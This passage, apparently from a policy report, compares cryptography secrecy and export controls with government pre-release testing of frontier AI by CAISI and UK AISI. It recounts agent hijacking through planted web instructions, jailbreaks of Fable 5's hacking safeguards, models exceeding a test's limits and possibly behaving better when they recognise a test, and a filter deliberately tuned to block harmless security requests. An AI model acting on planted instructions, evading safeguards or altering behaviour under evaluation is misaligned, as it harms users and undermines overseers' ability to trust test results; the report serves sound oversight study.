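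Anyone willing to give up a patent can avoid the Act by publishing first or by keeping the invention as a trade secret. Inman acknowledged that a secrecy order would have been out of the question if Davida had published in a journal. The inventors of both public-key methods applied for US patents only after describing their work in public, when an order could have achieved little. The government has also avoided patents to protect its own secrets. In 1937 an Army board decided that two inventions by William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, were too important to put in a patent application.

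### Voluntary review before publication

Inman wanted legal power over a small core of cryptographic research, with court review and compensation, and he wanted researchers to accept it. In 1978 he gave the first press interview by an NSA director and asked for a dialogue with universities. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, the NSA's chief lawyer, and Davida.

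The group did not seek security clearances, so the outside members had to take the NSA's concerns largely on trust. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed a trial of voluntary review instead, in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could also ignore the advice and publish.

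Davida alone voted against the proposal. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge people could apply directly, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. He had earlier told Congress that cheap microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into working machines overnight.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, which it settled with the authors. That is many papers for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Yet Pierce judged that the system had failed in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), quoting a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both accounts may be partly right, because some researchers, such as those at MIT, were already sending in their papers while others objected on principle. Neither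 Wallerstein nor Pierce counted the papers that the NSA never saw.

The NSA itself feared that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage, and that this would become more likely as businesses drew more people into the field. Reviewing 46 harmless papers would not protect against a damaging 47th whose author didn't take part. The journal's reviewers might also have a manuscript by the time the agency read it. The arrangement depended on a small group of researchers who mostly knew each other, and it became less useful as companies and foreign universities did more of the work.

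Some also argued for publishing on security grounds. Wallerstein pointed out that the US economy was coming to depend on electronic communications, so too much secrecy about encryption could leave it open to fraud and sabotage. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that broad secrecy would hold back science and eventually weaken US technology enough to harm national security.

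### Key-length limits and the disputes of the 1990s

The US government had more success controlling encryption products than controlling ideas. Selling an encryption device abroad required a State Department licence, on which the NSA gave technical advice. Few companies cared in fiscal year 1979, when such exports came to just $1.8 million. But by the 1990s, encryption was becoming part of ordinary software, and US firms complained that they were losing foreign customers.

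Officials relied heavily on key length when deciding which products companies could export. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with certain 40-bit ciphers. Some sold a weak version abroad and a strong one at home.

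A company can state a key length exactly, and an official can easily check it. But key length is only a rough measure of security, since a badly designed cipher can be weak even with a long key. Faster computers also made limits on key length outdated. The federal Data Encryption Standard, which IBM designed in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in under three days.

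The White House tried a different approach on April 16, 1993, when it announced the Escrowed Encryption Initiative (ACM, 1994). Manufacturers could put a strong encryption chip called Clipper in their telephones, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The scheme was voluntary, and few customers wanted it.

Free software was even harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government violated free speech by requiring the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling set no binding precedent.

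The US government gradually gave up its limits on encryption exports. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods. From January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. A 2010 rule replaced the 30-day review wait for most mass-market products with an online registration and yearly reports, according to the Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010). BIS has since dropped the registration. Key length still helps determine which products fall under the encryption controls, but a long key alone no longer prevents export.

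### How the export review works now

1. The exporter first decides how sensitive its product is under the rules. It can classify many ordinary products itself and export them immediately, though some of them require a yearly report.

2. More sensitive products need a classification request to BIS. BIS's *License Exception ENC* lists some of them, including certain network equipment, encryption source code that is not public, and products customised for governments.

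3. The exporter fills in a technical questionnaire, BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*. It asks for a plain description of the product, technical specifications and any earlier classifications. Further questions cover the encryption itself, including the algorithms, the key lengths and how the product manages its keys.

4. For one group of these products, the exporter can ship to a list of mostly allied countries as soon as it has submitted the request. It has to wait 30 days before exporting to most others, and BIS excludes a few heavily sanctioned countries altogether.

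5. The NSA sees the paperwork too. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* directs the yearly reports both to BIS and to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Under an older text in BIS's *Code of Federal Regulations*, the coordinator also reviews the classification requests.

6. For some of the sensitive products, the exporter then reports its sales twice a year. It does not need a new classification for a routine patch or upgrade, according to BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017).

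Codebreakers can learn from these filings which encryption a foreign customer may be using before they encounter it in an intercepted message. But the review applies only to exports. A company can sell the same product in the United States without telling BIS, so officials may learn about it well after its first customers do.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An encryption product has a known function, and its maker knows which algorithm it uses. A specialist can judge much of its strength from a written description. A description of a frontier model reveals much less about its abilities, so a compute threshold, though as easy to state as a key-length limit, is a weaker measure of the abilities that worry officials. A questionnaire for AI developers would also have to cover test results.

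Updates are also a bigger problem for AI. BIS can ignore most software patches because they leave the encryption unchanged. But an AI model can gain abilities after release, so a similar exemption could let important changes through.

Wallerstein argued that voluntary review suited cryptography better than most fields because only a few dozen researchers worked on it, few of their papers caused problems, and the NSA, which used cryptography itself, had the expertise to judge their work. By contrast, when the Commerce Department considered monitoring all published technical data, it estimated that about 1.5 million scientific and technical reports had appeared in the United States in 1978. It concluded that monitoring them would be costly and largely ineffective.

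Frontier AI resembles cryptography in that only a few companies can train the leading models. The NSA also knows a great deal about breaking into computers, so its staff could judge an attack that a model produced. But to judge the model, they would have to test it, whereas their predecessors could judge a new cipher by reading a paper about it.

Patent law would do little to help governments learn of AI capabilities before release, because a company can keep its training methods as trade secrets, and even if it patents one, the application need not describe what the finished model can do. Export reviews would miss a model that the developer uses only inside the country. An AI company can also develop a capability for months without telling anyone, a problem that did not arise with cryptography researchers who published their work.

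A delay could be more effective for AI than it was for cryptography. A mathematician who had read the RSA paper could reproduce the method, and a later secrecy order couldn't take that knowledge away. But someone who hears that a new AI model can find software flaws can't use it without access to the model or its weights. If the developer keeps the weights secure, officials can use a waiting period, such as the 30-day access period in the US executive order of June 2026, to test the model and get the flaws it finds repaired before outsiders can use it to exploit them.

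## Voluntary testing by government institutes before release

Officials need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers in the United States and Britain have mostly given it by agreement. The US agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that its main task, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, stayed largely the same. In 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023.

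### How an agreement with CAISI works

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements, which the US institute announced in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk notes that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the expansion as a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation.

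NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the agreements, but the government has not disclosed their detailed terms. CAISI can evaluate a model before its public release, test it again afterward, and do joint research with the developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

NIST writes that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so presumably they sometimes don't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access to its systems "at various stages of model development". Officials may therefore learn of a new capability while the developer is still working on the model.

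In a typical test of hacking ability, testers connect the model to a program that can run commands on a practice computer. The model proposes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers repeat the test several times because the same model can fail once and succeed the next time.

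Some questions are too secret for CAISI's ordinary tests. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Cleared experts could ask a model about nuclear weapon design and grade the answers themselves. But the model would have to run on a system that the developer can't observe, because a developer hosting it on its own servers could read the questions in its logs.

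After a test, CAISI can share its findings with the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST says the agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can't order a repair, delay a release or demand the next model. A White House official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and do not need the government's approval to release a model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But after the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, a developer may take CAISI's findings more seriously than its agreement requires.

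By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a lot for a small office, and it suggests that contact with the main developers had become routine. But NIST's total does not separate tests done before release from those done after, so we can't tell from it how often officials learned of a capability before the public did.

### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

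One of the best-documented results of these agreements concerns ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. These were conventional software flaws, and an attacker would also have had to get past OpenAI's other protections to exploit them.

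CAISI's staff kept working and found a way past those protections. They combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws, and that the company fixed them within one business day of learning about them.

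The case shows that government testers can find something a leading developer has missed. It also shows how quickly a company can respond, but OpenAI had a strong reason to protect its customers, and the repair was cheap. A developer might be less willing to act on a finding that its model can help design a pathogen, which might require a long delay or an expensive new safeguard.

In May 2025, UK AISI staff began working with OpenAI to try to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They worked in weekly rounds, with tools that OpenAI does not offer the public. The work began before OpenAI launched the two products that July and August. Regular rounds let testers report a weakness, wait for a fix and then attack the fixed version, which a single test just before launch would not allow.

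NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the two institutes' joint work with concrete security improvements at both companies. Most of these published results concern safeguards and product security. The companies and the institutes have said less publicly about what the models could do without safeguards, which a government preparing its defences would most want to know.

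### Tests of Chinese models after release

CAISI's agreements are with American companies, and it usually tests foreign models only after their release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. CAISI tested it later that month, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Officials who test such a model after release can still warn people about it, but they have no time to prepare before the public can use it.

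CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, gives a fuller picture of its methods. In April 2026 it ran the model on its own rented chips with the settings that the developer recommends. It used nine sets of test tasks, or benchmarks, covering hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares the results with those of American models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

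| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI combined such results into one number per model using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI chose the scores that best fit all the results, then scaled the ability scores so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6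 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put the model close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them contained tasks that were not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. But CAISI's single score gives all five subjects equal weight, so a high score in mathematics can offset a low one in hacking. An official worried about attacks on power stations would learn more from the hacking result in the first row of the table.

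The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is still disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* challenges CAISI's report, which shows American models pulling further ahead, by citing an independent index from Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly steady gap. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The findings probably differ partly because each body measured different things, since UK AISI compared the models on hacking. All of these estimates imply that an ability found in an unreleased American model may be freely available within a year, which limits how long a government's early knowledge of it stays useful.

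Officials had slightly more time with Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3. The company offered it as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, which would let anyone download the model and remove its safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23, a week after the model's release but four days before the deadline for publishing the weights.

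The testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. It made partial progress on many, scoring 32% overall, but never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for these comparisons. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

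The institutes also tested Kimi K3 in The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, the strongest American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

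### Why a test can understate a capability

That one success in ten illustrates why testers need time. If a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts, a team with time for only three attempts would see only failures about 73% of the time, and a team with time for ten would still see only failures about 35% of the time. An attacker who can run the model a thousand times would expect about 100 successes.

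The assessment of Kimi K3 was also limited. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers ran only some of their usual hacking tests, and its overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark. AISI planned to test it more fully once the weights were public. Extra time helped CAISI when it tested ChatGPT Agent, because its staff found the successful attack only after further analysis. If their access had ended a little earlier, they might have reported two flaws that seemed to do little harm.

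A model's score also depends on its instructions, tools and token budget. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI noted that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because testers set these up differently. It allowed 500,000 tokens on that benchmark, weighted by type, and a million on its hacking exercises. Attempts at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million. A model that fails with a small budget may have run out of tokens before finishing the task.

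CAISI checked its setup by repeating one of DeepSeek's published tests, and the matching result made a serious error unlikely. It also used the same tools and budgets for every model, which is fair for ranking them against each other. But to find out the most a model can do, a government should give each one whatever helps it most.

Even a thorough test goes out of date as the model improves. The agreements provide for testing after release, but their published outline does not require developers to submit updated models for testing before releasing them to customers.

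A newer problem is that models can recognise tests. If they behave differently when they do, the results may not predict their behaviour in ordinary use. UK AISI ran into this while investigating one of its own evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that in this test of hacking ability, which began on July 25, 2026, its models and another developer's went beyond the test's limits in some cases. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in a replay of the scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may be real, or partly a response to the test. This evidence concerns what models do when they could cause harm, and does not show that they hide their abilities. But when a model fails a test, testers have to consider that it may not have been trying.

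UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3, nine days after the test began. In response, OpenAI proposed closer monitoring, rules for stopping a test and faster notification. These precautions are sensible, but they could also make developers slower to hand over a model with its safeguards off.

Tests can also overstate abilities. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network, sets no penalty for triggering alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. A model may also do well on a public benchmark because the questions were in its training data. To avoid this, CAISI has worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale said that governments need tests built from data that models have never been trained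 on.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use. These results are evidence about both ability and safeguards, but making a weapon takes much more than a correct answer to a chemistry question. The better measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In November 2026 the US institute asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Developers had been submitting models for more than two years by then, but the government was still working out how to measure uplift, which was one of the things it most wanted to know.

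### CAISI's leaders, budget and public reports

CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. No statute requires companies to take part, so a developer could legally stop cooperating, and a new administration could drop the programme. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director in April, and the administration pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall took over, signed the May agreements and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Companies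 hand over unreleased models partly because they trust the testers, and that trust is hard to maintain when the director keeps changing.

In June the White House also limited what CAISI could tell the public. Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Wall Street Journal, June 9, 2026), cited in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), reports from unnamed sources that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The order put the NSA and other agencies in charge of a classified benchmark, and some officials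 complained that this gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

Publishing a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and it might reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. But Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the tests, as the dispute over DeepSeek V4 shows, and officials who rely on secret results lose that check.

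CAISI seems to have paused mainly its reports on American models, the ones it can see before release. AP reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The first claim seems too broad, because CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment in July, six weeks after the reported instruction to stop, and its draft guidance on uplift in November.

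Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. The change could help the government learn of dual-use capabilities early, since warnings would reach people who can act on them more directly, but it would help less if staff began to worry about which warnings were welcome.

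### Britain's access and the US-first request

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own, but the institute has had very good access. It has more money than CAISI, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Developers get skilled testing for free, and the British government learns about models trained across the Atlantic.

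This access also depended on the US government. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models.

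Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that month that it had no access to the model, which Anthropic said was available only to a group of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that the company had twice declined to submit a model within a month. But de Zoete also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

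The American request made some sense for a model that is good at hacking, because whoever has it first can fix their own systems before others learn where the vulnerabilities are. But British and American hospitals often run the same software, and a second team may find flaws the first one missed. A British government spokesperson said these risks "do not stop at national borders".

UK AISI can still test a model before release when US agencies test it first, if the developer allows enough time. If a developer sets aside four weeks and US agencies need two, UK AISI can use the other two. A developer that launches as soon as the US agencies finish gives UK AISI the model at the same time as everyone else.

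On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes, so it was unclear whether the institute had also received the Anthropic model it had missed.

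Narayan also said two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in the government's own systems, and that officials were trying to repair them faster. Asked how long the arrangement with Washington would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

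## What officials knew about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

These voluntary arrangements were already in place when Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. During that time, its staff learned that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in some of the world's most widely used software, and decided whom to tell. On June 9, the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. By Anthropic's account, American and British officials had helped test its safeguards beforehand. The US government still restricted the model three days after its release, after a warning from Amazon.

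### Mythos Preview before its announcement

The internal dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time the company reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff then found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help.

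The Pentagon publicly broke with Anthropic three days after internal use of the model began, so the company had to decide during that dispute what to tell the government about a powerful hacking tool.

Outsiders first heard about the model in late March, when a draft blog post leaked because Anthropic had misconfigured its website software, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In the draft, Anthropic warned that models like this one would soon exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Both American officials and foreign intelligence services could read the leaked text.

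Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before announcing it on April 7. They included staff at CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian government systems and critical infrastructure, and at CAISI. The company had also offered to help the government evaluate the model, though it was unclear whether officials had accepted. Platformer doesn't date the briefings, so officials may have had weeks of warning or only days.

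Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, "including government organizations", to study risks such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The system card does not name these organisations in its account of outside testing. But Anthropic published the card on April 7 and says it took the testers' results into account, so at least some government testing must have come before the announcement.

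On that day Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Some private companies were therefore using it on their own systems in March, around the time a leak revealed its existence to the public.

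### Which agencies could use the model

The NSA was among the first US agencies to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the organisations with access, and a source told Axios that the NSA was one of the others. One source said the model was used more widely within the Defense Department. It was unclear how the NSA used it, but other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws.

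CAISI was reportedly also testing the model in April. CISA had no access to it, according to two sources cited in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. CISA officials could therefore warn power companies and banks that better hacking tools were coming, but they could not run the model on the software those companies use and tell them what to repair.

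It's unclear why CISA was left out. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration had also been shifting influence over cyber policy to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who was negotiating access for more civilian agencies. The Treasury was also negotiating. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed government use of the model with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The next steps were expected to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

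Agencies without the model could learn from organisations that had it, but Anthropic's confidentiality terms initially restricted what those organisations could share. The company later revised the terms so that partners could share findings with regulators, other companies' security teams and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A bank that found a flaw in software used across its industry could then tell its regulator, which might previously have had to wait for the software's maker to publish a fix.

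Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed officials in Britain as well as the United States. The NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos Preview through UK AISI, so a foreign intelligence agency had access to the model in April while the main US agency for civilian cyber defence did not. Governments that Anthropic had not briefed had to rely on the leak and the April announcement.

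On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It said this followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, software maintainers and the US government. Many of the new organisations supplied power, water, health care or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list them. A Latent Space news digest, also titled *Expanding Project Glasswing*, cited unnamed sources who said the plan covered NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

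### What Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could do

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in FFmpeg, a program that many others use to handle video, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

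By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. A government cannot judge how much danger it faces from that count alone, because many flaws are difficult to exploit. An attacker has to write a program that reliably uses the flaw to do something useful, such as read a secret file, and the computer's other defences may prevent that.

Anthropic measured several of these steps separately. The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covers Mythos Preview, its successor Mythos 5, and Opus 4.8, which was then the most capable Claude model available to the public without Fable 5's special restrictions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off.

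| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes up-to-date open-source software | 76.7% | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Use such a flaw to write data into memory, or do worse | 31.1% | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Write a full working attack on part of the Firefox browser | 70.8% | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as the Mythos models at reproducing known flaws, but it rarely managed the complete Firefox attack. The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Anthropic removed some of the browser's protections and gave the models crashes that another model had already found. But all three models faced the same task, and the Mythos models did far better. Officials had more reason to worry about the new models' ability to exploit flaws than their ability to find them.

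UK AISI ran its own tests on early copies of Mythos 5. In six of ten attempts, the model took over The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, which matched Mythos Preview's result. Mythos Preview had also succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but Mythos 5 never succeeded there. Nobody was defending either network, as in the institute's other simulations. UK AISI concluded that both models could attack small, weakly protected networks once they had a way in.

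Early knowledge of the flaws was useful only if somebody fixed them. Anthropic said in June that defenders were now held back by the work of checking reports, passing them to the right people and installing patches, rather than by finding flaws. An agency with early access to the model could find more flaws in its systems than its staff could fix before other developers matched the model, which Anthropic expected within six to twelve months.

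### Testing before Fable 5's release

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names. It gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, "in collaboration with the US government", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It gave the public Fable 5, which had the same weights but extra safeguards to keep people from using its hacking ability.

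Those safeguards worked in two stages. A small detector monitored the model's internal activity during every conversation and flagged anything that resembled hacking. A second AI model then examined the flagged conversations and helped determine which to block. In most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, and the user got a notice. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made the filter too strict, so it also blocked many harmless requests from security workers.

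Before the release, UK AISI tried to break the final version of these safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. They were still trying when the model came out. Anthropic published these interim results in the system card on release day.

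In a public competition, other testers made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 but succeeded on only two fairly simple tasks. Trajectory Labs, a security firm, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite those similar safeguards, but spent five days adapting its method to the ones Anthropic planned to launch. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock nearly everything the safeguards were meant to block.

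It is less clear how much testing the US government did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the release. But the system card's chapter on hacking names no US agency among the testers, and Anthropic has not said what share of those hours was the government's. Anthropic later said that CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards, but it gave no dates, so CAISI may have tested the original ones only after the release.

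Anyone could read in the system card on June 9 that government testers had partly broken Fable 5's safeguards within hours. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It justified the release by arguing that attackers would need a lot of time and money to find one, and that it could detect and stop them before they did much damage.

### Amazon's warning and the letter of June 12

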